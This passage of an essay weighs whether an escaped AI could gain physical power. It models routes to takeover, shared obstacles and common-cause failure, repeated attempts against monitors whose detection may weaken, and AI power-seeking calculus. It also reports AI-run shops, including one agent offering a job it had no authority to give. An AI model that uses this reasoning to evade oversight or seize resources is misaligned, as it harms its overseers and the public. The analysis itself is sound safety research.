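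Luuk also sets out what a fast catastrophe would require, where "fast" means between minutes and a couple of weeks. A superintelligent AI must exist. It must already have the crucial knowledge or acquire it quickly, and it must quickly turn that knowledge into control over something catastrophic. Then somebody, or the AI itself, must misuse that control at once. All of these conditions must hold, so a fast catastrophe can't happen if the crucial knowledge has to come from slow experiments.

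Luuk names two cases in which the chain does not break. In one, everything the AI needs is digital, so it can test ideas at computer speed. In the other, a machine that could cause a catastrophe already exists and the AI only needs permission to use it, like Sotala's example of the person authorised to control a nuclear arsenal. If the chain breaks only because experiments take months or years, that delay does not protect against an AI that can wait.

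### What published scenarios assume

Ricón expected to find more detailed scenarios than he did. Authors often just asserted that an AI would win, and pointed to advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or a superhuman ability to manipulate people. Lee also found little detail in *Superintelligence*, which by his count spends less than three pages on how a takeover might concretely work. Ricón concludes that without nanotechnology an AI would need either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots. He is unsure whether it could develop good robots without trial and error or experts on site.

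Ricón removed the three assumed powers to see how much danger was left, and decided that there was still plenty. He imagines a company with as many people as Google, where everybody can share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than normal. He believes this company could threaten humanity's existence "if allowed enough time". His view is compatible with most of what the sceptics say about slow experiments, but not with the idea that AI would stay harmless.

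One critique of Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* began as an attempt to turn it into a concrete scenario set around 2036. Karnofsky says little about international politics, so the critic adds a rivalry between the United States and China over chips, territory and raw materials. At 2021 prices, the $10^{30}$ operations Karnofsky assumes for training would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. The critic therefore expects a government to pay for the project or at least direct it.

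The country that got there first might keep its monopoly for only six months to two years, and it would want results it could use quickly. It might use its AIs for drones, mines and surveillance before open-ended research, and a rival that saw itself losing might attack first. The critic also asks what a commodity trading firm would do with a million new employees. Somebody would have to write job descriptions and set up a chain of command, and any new product would still need manufacturing, trials and regulatory approval.

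These additions make a sudden, united revolt by hundreds of millions of research AIs look less likely. But they also make it easier for the AIs in Karnofsky's story to get the headquarters they need, where nobody can switch them off. The critic argues that governments in a tense world would build such places themselves, as hardened research sites with their own power supply and isolated staff who put the nation first. The rivalry would give AIs the manpower and infrastructure that Lee says they lack, without their having to trick anyone. The critic still considers an AI takeover plausible.

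### Obstacles that most routes share

Most of the sceptics' objections concern shared obstacles, which each block many routes to physical power, so replying that the AI would take a different route is not enough to answer them. For example, an AI that wants a nanofactory or a robot army needs somewhere to test its designs and people who will not report it. Lee adds that an AI that killed everybody would lose the staff who keep its data centres running.

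Each of them also leaves some routes open, and they are not always the same ones.

| Shared obstacle | Routes it hinders | Routes that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people who will keep a secret for months or years | Hidden weapons projects, private armies | Work that looks like an ordinary job; machines already on a network |
| Waiting for physical tests | New weapons, new kinds of robot | Weapons and machines that already exist |
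| Money that authorities can freeze | Hiring, buying and renting under a false name | Volunteers; staff and equipment that an organisation has put under the AI's direction |
| Detection | Large construction projects, attacks with long preparation | Activity that people have approved |
| Needing staff to run the AI's computers | Plans that kill those staff or drive them away | Plans that keep society working; attacks by an AI that does not try to survive |

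An AI that people have openly put in charge of staff, money and machines avoids most of these obstacles, so the sceptics' case is much stronger when the AI has escaped than when an organisation relies on it.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their argument on the question of who is in charge. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They consider "superintelligence" incoherent as usually conceived, and they replace "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power. They think the property that matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people gained their power through tools and that AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people using AI.

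A developer can make a system more capable by improving the system. But a 2025 guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in the newsletter of the same name, says that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In the machine shop example, a better model does not change the bank's rule that a person has to sign.

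This distinction explains why rising test scores are weak evidence of physical reach, but it does not rule out turning capability into power. A better model is also better at finding a bank with looser rules, and a manufacturer has more reason to put it in charge of purchasing. The guide concedes in a footnote that its authors are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. Its main argument, however, is that external limits would hold even then.

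The words "and should be" make their thesis partly a recommendation, and Lee's is too. He calls his approach "physicalism", which means keeping people firmly in control of the physical world. He would protect power plants and factories from hacking, and put safety-critical computers on separate networks that workers on site control. He wants militaries to keep people in command of drones. Before self-driving cars or humanoid robots become common, he thinks governments should ask whether a hostile AI could use them, and perhaps require a manual override or limit their number. Lee argues that limiting the harm a rogue AI can do is easier than preventing every rogue AI from existing. He also points out that most of these precautions would be worth taking against terrorists and foreign governments anyway.

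Luuk similarly recommends restricting what AI systems are permitted to do and keeping dangerous knowledge secret. In his simulated physical setting, a highly intelligent agent was 82 times as fast as one that chose almost at random. When some steps needed slow authorisation, it was 43 times as fast.

These are sensible policies, but the need for them weakens the prediction, because it implies that AI could reach physical assets if people didn't work to keep it away. Lee more or less accepts this, writing that a takeover might become more plausible once robots do a large share of physical work, which he thought could happen in a few decades.

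The argument from physical limits is still current. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a reply to the objection that AI has no body. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve human institutions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map the arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that guests who disagree about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Optimists can also make their case without appealing to physical limits. Yann LeCun, for instance, expects people's own AI assistants to filter out attempts at manipulation, much as spam filters block junk email.

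### Claims that events can test

Several of the sceptics' statements are specific enough to compare with what has happened since. The forum critic and Ricón made the first four in 2022, Lee made the next four in 2023, and the last dates from 2025:

- An AI will need years to develop a new weapon, because thinking cannot replace building and testing.
- An AI will have trouble learning to manage large numbers of people, because the usual training methods suit this skill badly.
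- AI will not discover kinds of manipulation that go far beyond what a skilled human con artist can do. Ricón said he would take the possibility more seriously if somebody found a technique that worked surprisingly well.
- An advanced AI can usefully copy itself only to large data centres, and decent security there could stop it.
- An AI may fool some people, but it will not get a significant number to help it in secret for months or years.
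- Few if any robots can repair power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.
- Attacks on physical infrastructure could become 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging and still be only a nuisance. Lee based this on three past hacks.
- If AI takes over, it will do so gradually over several decades, and people will have time to change course.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

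The claim about robots is the easiest to check because anyone can observe what robots do. The claim about a takeover lasting decades is the hardest to check because the early years of a gradual takeover would look much like no takeover.

At least one doubter has changed position on robots. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin describes having thought that industrial robots trained with AI were not going to happen, because training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and the resulting robots could not compete on price with conventionally programmed ones. Constantin now lists this view as one example of having "seriously underrated the AI industry", but still doubts that current models have the kind of goal-seeking an AI would need to protect itself and accumulate resources reliably.

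## When doubtful routes add up and when they fail together

Two people can agree on the chance that each route works and still disagree on the chance that at least one does. Suppose both give each of ten routes a 5% chance of getting an AI to some physical goal. One thinks the ten small chances add up to a large one. The other expects the routes to fail for the same few reasons, so that having ten is hardly better than having one. This is the first point on which the two sides disagree, and some of it is arithmetic.

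The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrations. Nobody has measured the chance that any of these routes would work, and the numbers would differ for another AI or goal. The examples only show how much the overall chance of success depends on how the routes are related.

### Ten routes at 5%

Routes are independent if learning that one has failed tells you nothing about whether another will work. Let $p_i$ be the probability that route $i$ works. It fails with probability $1-p_i$, and for independent routes the chance that they all fail is the product of these numbers. In every other case at least one works, so

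$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A long list of unlikely routes can look frightening because the chance that at least one works grows with the number of routes. If ten routes each have an independent 5% chance of working, all ten fail with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one works. That chance rises to 79% with thirty such routes and to more than 99% with a hundred.

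Without independence, the individual chances only set limits. The total cannot be lower than the chance of the most promising route, because whenever that route works, at least one works. It also cannot be higher than the sum of all the chances, since the sum counts every possible success at least once and counts some of them several times. Therefore

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one works}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

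If each of ten routes has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if all ten work in exactly the same circumstances, and 50% if no two ever work in the same circumstances. An example of the 50% case is a key that has a 50% chance of existing and, if it exists, is held by one of ten people, each equally likely to have it. Asking one person has a 5% chance of producing the key, and asking all ten has a 50% chance.

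So independence isn't a neutral default when nobody knows how the routes are related. If each of ten routes has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A longer list widens the range, and with a hundred such routes it runs from 5% to 100%.

### One obstacle in front of every route

Now suppose that all ten routes need money that the authorities do not freeze. Let $g$ be the probability that this obstacle is absent, meaning that the AI can keep and spend its money. If the obstacle is present, no route works. If it is absent, each route works with probability $q$, independently of the others. Each route then has an overall chance of $gq$, and the total is

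$$P(\text{at least one works}) = g\,\big[1-(1-q)^n\big]$$

With $g = 20\%$ and $q = 25\%$, each route still has a 5% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.75^{10})$, or 19%, instead of 40%. If all ten routes work when the obstacle is absent and none work when it is present, and it is absent with probability 5%, the chance that at least one works is 5%.

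| Illustrative number of routes, each at 5% | Independent routes | Shared obstacle, absent with probability 20% | Shared obstacle that decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 20% | 5% |

When routes share an obstacle, the total chance of success can never exceed the chance that the obstacle is absent, however many routes there are. An eleventh route that also needs the money raises the total from 18.9% to 19.2%. An eleventh route with the same 5% chance that does not need the money raises it to 22.9%, an increase more than ten times as large. Twenty more ways to hire strangers, all of which need money, would therefore raise the total very little.

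Each obstacle that sceptics name leaves some routes open, so the ten routes may not all face the same one. If they instead fall into two groups of five, each with its own unrelated obstacle, then with the same numbers as before, each group has a 15% chance of containing a route that works. The chance that at least one of the ten works is then 28%. The true figure could easily lie between the two sides' answers, and where it lies depends on how many different obstacles there are.

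A shared obstacle also changes what people should learn from a success or a failure. If the routes are independent and one works, each of the others still has a 5% chance of working. In the example with the frozen money, one success proves that the obstacle is absent, which raises the chance for each of the others to 25%. Sceptics who rely on a shared obstacle should therefore be more alarmed than anyone else when one route works, but they can also draw more comfort from failures. If all ten routes fail, the chance that the obstacle is absent falls from 20% to about 1.4%.

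### How engineers treat a common cause

Engineers faced this problem long ago in the safety systems of nuclear plants. One of their tools is the fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the events that could produce it. Some researchers have drawn fault trees for AI catastrophes. An OR gate in the tree means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. If a reactor has three separate cooling systems, the loss of all cooling sits above an AND gate because all three must fail. Multiplying the three small probabilities of failure gives a very small one, but this is correct only if nothing can disable all three systems together.

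On 22 March 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama knocked out all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and many of those of a second. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks around the seals where electric cables passed through a wall. Air flowing through a crack sucked the flame into a polyurethane foam seal, and the fire spread to the cables on both sides of the wall, damaging more than 1,600 of them. Woods, Salley and Nowlen write in *A Short History of Fire Safety Research* that it burned for almost eight hours, partly because the operators were afraid that water would short out vital safety equipment.

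The plant had two separate sets of safety equipment so that one could take over from the other, but the cables that controlled them could burn in the same fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nobody had expected a fire to affect both sets. There had been warnings, since candles had started fires like this several times before, and each time the workers had beaten out the flames with a flashlight.

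The simplest way to put such an event into the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. It divides the failures of a component into those that come from the component itself and a fraction $\beta$ that come from a common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. If each of $n$ components fails with probability $q$, then

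$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^n$$

If three pumps each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a common cause that disables all three, they fail together about one time in a thousand. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, say the reason to study such failures is that they can undo the benefit of having spares.

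An AI's routes are like spare pumps, since the AI fails only if all of them fail. However, most of its routes would probably fail anyway, so a common cause makes less difference than it does with pumps. In the example with frozen money, the shared obstacle raises the chance that all ten routes fail from 60% to 81%, which matters but is far less than a thousandfold increase.

Safeguards are much more like the pumps. A bank's checks, a laboratory's screening of its customers and a company's monitoring of its models might each fail only rarely, but together they are weaker than they look if all three rely on the same identity document, because one good forgery gets past them all. Common-cause failure therefore weakens the sceptics' case when it rests on the number of defences, even though it supports their doubts about an AI's routes.

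Engineers look for a specific reason why components might fail together, such as the same manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings, rather than assuming a common cause wherever they can imagine one. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory have warned that uncertainty in the modelling can also lead analysts to overestimate shared failures, according to an NRC report. A sceptic who says that the routes will fail together should likewise name a specific cause they share. Saying "they all need money" does this reasonably well, but saying "they are all far-fetched" does not, because ten plans can be far-fetched for ten different reasons.

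After the fire, the NRC wrote new rules, which took effect in 1980. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, plant owners had to show that a fire in any one area would leave at least one system able to cool the reactor core. One accepted way was to keep duplicate equipment at least 20 feet apart, with nothing combustible in between, and to install automatic fire detection and suppression. Plants also needed a shutdown station that did not depend on the main control room. Adding more pumps would not have been enough, because the rules required separation.

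Browns Ferry also partly supports the other side. The operators kept the core from melting by lowering the pressure in the reactor and cooling it with a makeshift arrangement that used a condensate booster pump. Woods and colleagues write that the operators had to try several untested recovery actions. So an unplanned route worked after the fire had disabled the planned ones. But the operators had a control room, trained staff and a working pump, which is more than an escaped AI would start with.

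### Stages, and alternatives at each stage

In practice each route has stages, although so far we have treated it as a single event with one probability. Most of the probabilities that sceptics multiply together are those of the stages within a route.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk model conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions to all hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Its example of a conjunctive model is Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI, which has six conditions. Its disjunctive example is Soares's argument that ruin can come about in many ways. It adds that both kinds of model are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is.

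Suppose that the machine shop needs four stages: money, a tenant, working equipment and honest reports about whether it works. If each stage has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the AI gets its workshop with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Now give it three independent ways through each stage, each with a 50% chance. It gets through a stage unless all three ways fail, which happens one time in eight, so

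$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - 0.5^3\big)^4 = 0.875^4 \approx 0.59$$

The project's chance of success has risen from 6% to 59%, even though no single route has become more likely to work. But a single stage without alternatives can lower that chance a great deal. If there is only one way to find a tenant and three ways to complete each of the other stages, the chance falls to 33%.

With three ways through each of four stages, there are 81 complete routes, each with about a 6% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 59%. Someone who treated the routes as independent would put it at more than 99%, but the routes share steps, so one failed step blocks every route that uses it. Someone could make the same mistake with a long list of takeover scenarios that all begin with the AI making money online.

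Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

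Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes three things that can go wrong. First, the forecaster has to estimate each stage assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded, and people rarely adjust their estimates enough for successes they only imagine. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching a stage, or of skipping it. Trump, for example, never faced the convention fight that Silver had listed last. Third, people tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. According to the article, a low estimate in August 2015 may have been reasonable, and Silver more likely erred in what he expected to happen if Trump got through the early stages.

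The machine shop example has the same problem. An AI that has kept a bank account open for months has already shown that it can satisfy people who check documents, so it would probably have a better than 50% chance with a landlord. If the first stage has a 50% chance and success there raises each later stage to 90%, the chance of passing all four stages is about 36%, not 6%.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not reason in stages at all. That goes too far. The probability that four things all happen really is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

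$$P(A \cap B \cap C \cap D) = P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A \cap B)\,P(D\mid A \cap B \cap C)$$

This holds whether or not the stages are independent, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities is valid. Mistakes come from bad estimates or from treating a stage as necessary when it isn't.

Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that every probability in the estimate was conditional on the earlier ones, as a footnote had said, and that no alternative path was likely enough to matter. He had wanted cryonics to work and had set a threshold for signing up before doing the calculation. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* also points out that businesses routinely use this step-by-step method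 to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and that it works fairly well. But businesses can count how many customers they lose at each step, while nobody has such counts for an AI trying to build a workshop, let alone rule a country.

A recent exchange about AI shows both the use and the weakness of the method. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or lasting loss of control from misaligned AI by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8$. The last number is the chance that a superintelligence could kill or otherwise disempower everyone if nothing else had stopped it. So a relative optimist gives 80% to the step that most concerns physical power. Nearly all the optimism comes from the steps about whether AI will be aligned and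 whether people will shut it down in time.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but says that calling each stage's probability conditional does not make it accurate. It objects especially to taking an "outside view" of each stage separately, meaning a general estimate made without examining the details. Suppose someone decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI sounds reasonable for each of the next hundred years. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of doom within the century, although the person never thought about any particular year.

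Just as dividing success into many stages can make it look too unlikely, dividing it into many routes can make it look too likely. A cautious person may hesitate to put even a far-fetched route below 1%. If a hundred independent routes each get 1%, the estimated chance that at least one works is 63%, even if the right figure for most of them was one in a million.

According to a reply to the question *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, this is a false dichotomy because such an event can be written in either form. For example, "(A and B) or C" is logically the same condition as "(A or C) and (B or C)". The form also changes when we describe the opposite outcome. If an AI succeeds when any of ten routes works, then people stay safe only when all ten fail. Soares's argument is likewise disjunctive about ruin because it is conjunctive about survival. We therefore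 can't tell how likely an argument's conclusion is just from the argument being disjunctive.

### Whether the AI would know which route works

The statement "one of them may work" can mean three things, and the formula for independent routes does not distinguish between them.

The claim that an AI might succeed by some route can mean three things. It may express ignorance, as when either a certain laboratory would make and ship whatever an AI ordered without asking questions or no laboratory would, and we don't know which. It may refer to chance, as when success depends on whether a tired clerk checks a form properly that afternoon. Or it may mean that the AI can try one route after another until something works.

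Suppose that each of the ten routes either works reliably or doesn't work at all, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being one that works. The chance that at least one works is then 40%. An AI that knows which routes work succeeds 40% of the time. An AI that knows no more than we do, and gets only one attempt, succeeds 5% of the time. So the AI's chance of success is 40% only if it can recognise a working route or try all ten.

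Partial knowledge gives a result in between. Suppose the AI can examine each route beforehand, and it approves 80% of the routes that would work and 20% of those that would not. Most of the approved routes would still fail, because most routes don't work. An AI that picks one of the approved routes succeeds about 16% of the time, which is three times as good as guessing but well short of 40%.

How much an AI could find out beforehand depends on the route. On a computer, it can often check with little effort. Claude Mythos Preview read a university's script and found the flaw before using it. An AI can also read a bank's published rules or compare the terms of a thousand landlords. It is much harder to find out beforehand whether a particular employee will talk to the police, whether an account is already being watched, or whether a machine that nobody has built will work. An AI could learn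 some of this only by trying, and the attempt might expose it.

Greater intelligence helps mostly when the doubt comes from not knowing which route works. A better planner can identify that route, which is a reason to expect it to get more out of the same list than a person would. Intelligence helps less when the outcome depends on chance, although a good planner can choose steps that depend less on luck. If the shared obstacle exists, no route on the list will work, however good the planner is.

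### Trying again after a failure

An AI that cannot tell which route will work may still succeed if it survives its failures. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let $d$ be the chance that somebody stops the AI for good after an attempt that fails. Write $s$ for the chance that it eventually succeeds. Either the first attempt works, or it fails and nobody stops the AI, in which case the AI is back where it started:

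$$s = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,s$$

Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $d = 50\%$, the AI eventually succeeds 9.5% of the time, not quite double its chance from a single attempt. With $d = 5\%$, it succeeds 51% of the time. If nobody ever stops it, it is certain to succeed eventually. The result depends on how $p$ compares with $d$, so an AI whose plans rarely work can still do well if people catch it even more rarely.

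*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. This suggests that $d$ will fall unless people find other ways to detect failed attempts.

The formula favors the AI in several ways. It allows unlimited attempts, and if there is time for only ten, the 51% falls to 33%. It also assumes that failures don't set the AI back and that its opponents don't learn from them, but a bank that has caught one false company will look harder for the next. However, the formula also leaves out that the AI learns from its failures.

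The most important assumption is that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This is reasonable for the tired clerk, who may be more careless tomorrow, but wrong for a fixed obstacle. In the earlier case, the obstacle is absent with probability 20% and each attempt then works 25% of the time, so the AI's first attempt again has a 5% chance of success. But even with $d = 5\%$ and unlimited attempts, the AI eventually succeeds only about 17% of the time, rather than the 51% expected if attempts were independent, because the obstacle blocks every attempt in four cases out of five.

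The value of $d$ also depends on the kind of attempt. If an AI that runs a manufacturer's purchasing orders the wrong steel, somebody sends the steel back and the AI carries on. Nobody would regard this as a failed attempt. A failed attack on an army's command system would probably lead to the largest search for an AI that anyone could organise. In general, the higher the level of influence, the harder people would try to prevent a second attempt. Repetition therefore helps an AI most when it wants single effects or a steady supply of ordinary work, and least when it openly attempts to gain lasting control. However, an AI could use many harmless-looking failures to prepare for a single serious attempt.

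### Whether a small chance is worth taking

An AI that might fail also has to decide whether to try. The 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists five things that affect this decision: how good the AI's best harmless alternative is, how much it values what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. The framework applies only to an AI that makes and follows plans and cares about some outcome in the world for long enough that power would be useful.

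In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith illustrates the choice with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. She would have to lie and steal, which she may not want to do. If she succeeds, she will have to leave her life behind and hide in another country under a new name. If she fails, she may go to prison. Whether the theft is worth it depends a great deal on how much she likes her job.

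Carlsmith gives no formula, but the framework assumes something close to expected value, so a simple one fits. Let $V$ be the value of success, less the AI's dislike of what it has to do to get there, $F$ the value of failure, and $B$ the value of the best harmless alternative. An attempt is worth making if $sV + (1-s)F > B$, which means that

$$s > \frac{B-F}{V-F}$$

Suppose that failure is worth 0 to the AI and success is worth 100. If its ordinary existence is worth 60, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60%, so even the 51% from repeated attempts is too low. A 5% chance is worth taking only if the alternative is worth less than 5. An AI that expects its developers to delete it next week might be in that position. So might the AIs in Sotala's scenario, which attack early because a rival might move first.

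Having many routes can make an AI more likely to attempt a takeover, both by raising its chance of success and by letting it avoid actions it does not want to take. If training has made an AI unwilling to lie, but it has a hundred easy ways to take over, it will probably find one that involves nothing it would count as a lie. Carlsmith points out that such an AI also does not have to worry about failing, so even a slight preference for power would be enough to make it act.

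Having ten doubtful routes to power does not leave an AI free to avoid the methods it is averse to. If its only options are to hack data centres or deceive people, even a rough aversion to hacking and deceit might be enough to stop it. A route can also destroy what the AI hoped to gain. Carlsmith compares this to someone who would like to rule a peaceful kingdom but could only take it over by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that could cause a catastrophe but could not control what came after might have little reason to cause one.

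So if there is a 40% chance that some route would work, the chance of a takeover is much lower, because the AI might not know which route it was and might think the odds too poor to try. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about AIs that decide for themselves whether to seek power and decide sensibly. An AI that overestimates its chances may try anyway, and a person who orders an AI to try may care much less than the AI does about what happens to it if the attempt fails.

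Carlsmith also does not think people can rely on an AI's odds staying low. They can keep the odds low by limiting the AI's options, for instance with better security and monitoring. But he expects that restricting a superintelligence would take a lot of work by other very capable AIs, which might themselves want power. Copies of the same model are likely to share faults, and Carlsmith thinks some of this similarity may extend to models that different companies train by similar methods. If one AI guards another and both have the same fault, they may go wrong together even if they never communicate.

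## Hiring and persuading people

In 2023, Lee predicted that an AI could fool some people but could not get many to help it in secret for months or years. If he was right, most routes to physical power share this obstacle. AI agents have since run shops, hired staff, argued with thousands of strangers and drawn crowds, so there is now some evidence to test his prediction.

### What an AI agent can earn

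An AI with no owner to pay its bills would have to earn money, and the obvious honest way is freelance work online. The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do such work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, game development and video animation. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them and earned more than $140,000. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

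The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Some of the increase comes from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticises each piece of work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. Newer models have probably raised the figure again.

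The average project paid a little under $600, so at Fable 5's success rate, an agent that attempted every project and was paid only for acceptable work would earn roughly $92 per attempt. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, a cap that most attempts were meant to stay under, so the agent could make a profit or a loss depending on how much it spent. It would also disappoint more than five clients for every one it satisfied, which would soon ruin its reputation on any freelance site.

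An agent that chose its jobs carefully would do better. Current models can finish some coding and digital art jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music. An agent might also get paid for bad work. When asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The evaluators noticed because they opened the files, which a client in a hurry might not do.

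Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price and deal with people who try to cheat, as does someone running a shop.

### Shops run by AI

Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs have had AI agents run a small shop in Anthropic's offices since 2025. The shopkeeper, a version of Claude called Claudius, lost money at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote.

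Claudius remained easy to fool. An employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for his choice of name for the AI's manager, and Claudius then announced that a man called Mihir was the new chief executive. The project's supervisors had to take control back from him. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. At the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away all its stock.

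Writers on AI takeover usually worry about an AI manipulating people, but an AI with money to spend also attracts people who want to trick it out of that money. Claudius had supervisors to rescue it, whereas an escaped AI would have nobody to ask for help, though a more capable model would presumably be harder to trick.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and asked an AI agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. By September it had $60,000 left, and the store's sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to press reports collected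 in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not among the strongest models of 2026, so a stronger model might do better. But an escaped AI with Luna's results would be spending its savings to keep itself running.

Luna had no trouble finding workers, and Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time. At a café that Andon Labs also runs, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help. In these cases, people have done physical work under an AI's direction for months.

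Luna has been a weak manager, though. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, so for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. One of the founders said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna also tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan by mistake, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

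One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the sales floor. Luna has also mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and keeps asking him to remove it. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off.

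This clerk uses his own judgment to keep the shop going. In the machine shop example, the AI would need somebody like him, and it would struggle to tell if it had hired somebody worse.

The staff also know that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. So the shop provides good evidence that people will take everyday instructions from an AI backed by a company, but little evidence about whether they would do so if nobody backed it.

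### Whose money it is

In each of these businesses, the money legally belongs to a company. Anthropic did not give Claudius a way to make payments, so Claudius had to ask a person before buying anything. Luna could use a card, but the card and the lease were in Andon Labs' name. In September, Andon Labs announced that it would open its platform, Pion, to other organisations so they could hand a business over to agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and banking. Giving an agent a bank account is therefore technically easy.

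An AI system can't open a bank account in its own name because it is not a legal person. Banks in the United States have to verify who is opening an account, so they collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from an individual, and documents from a company. Somebody else therefore has to be the customer and answer for what the agent spends. This is hardly an obstacle for an agent whose owner wants it to have money. An escaped AI would have to find a willing owner or use somebody else's identity, and the bank could freeze the account as soon as it became suspicious.

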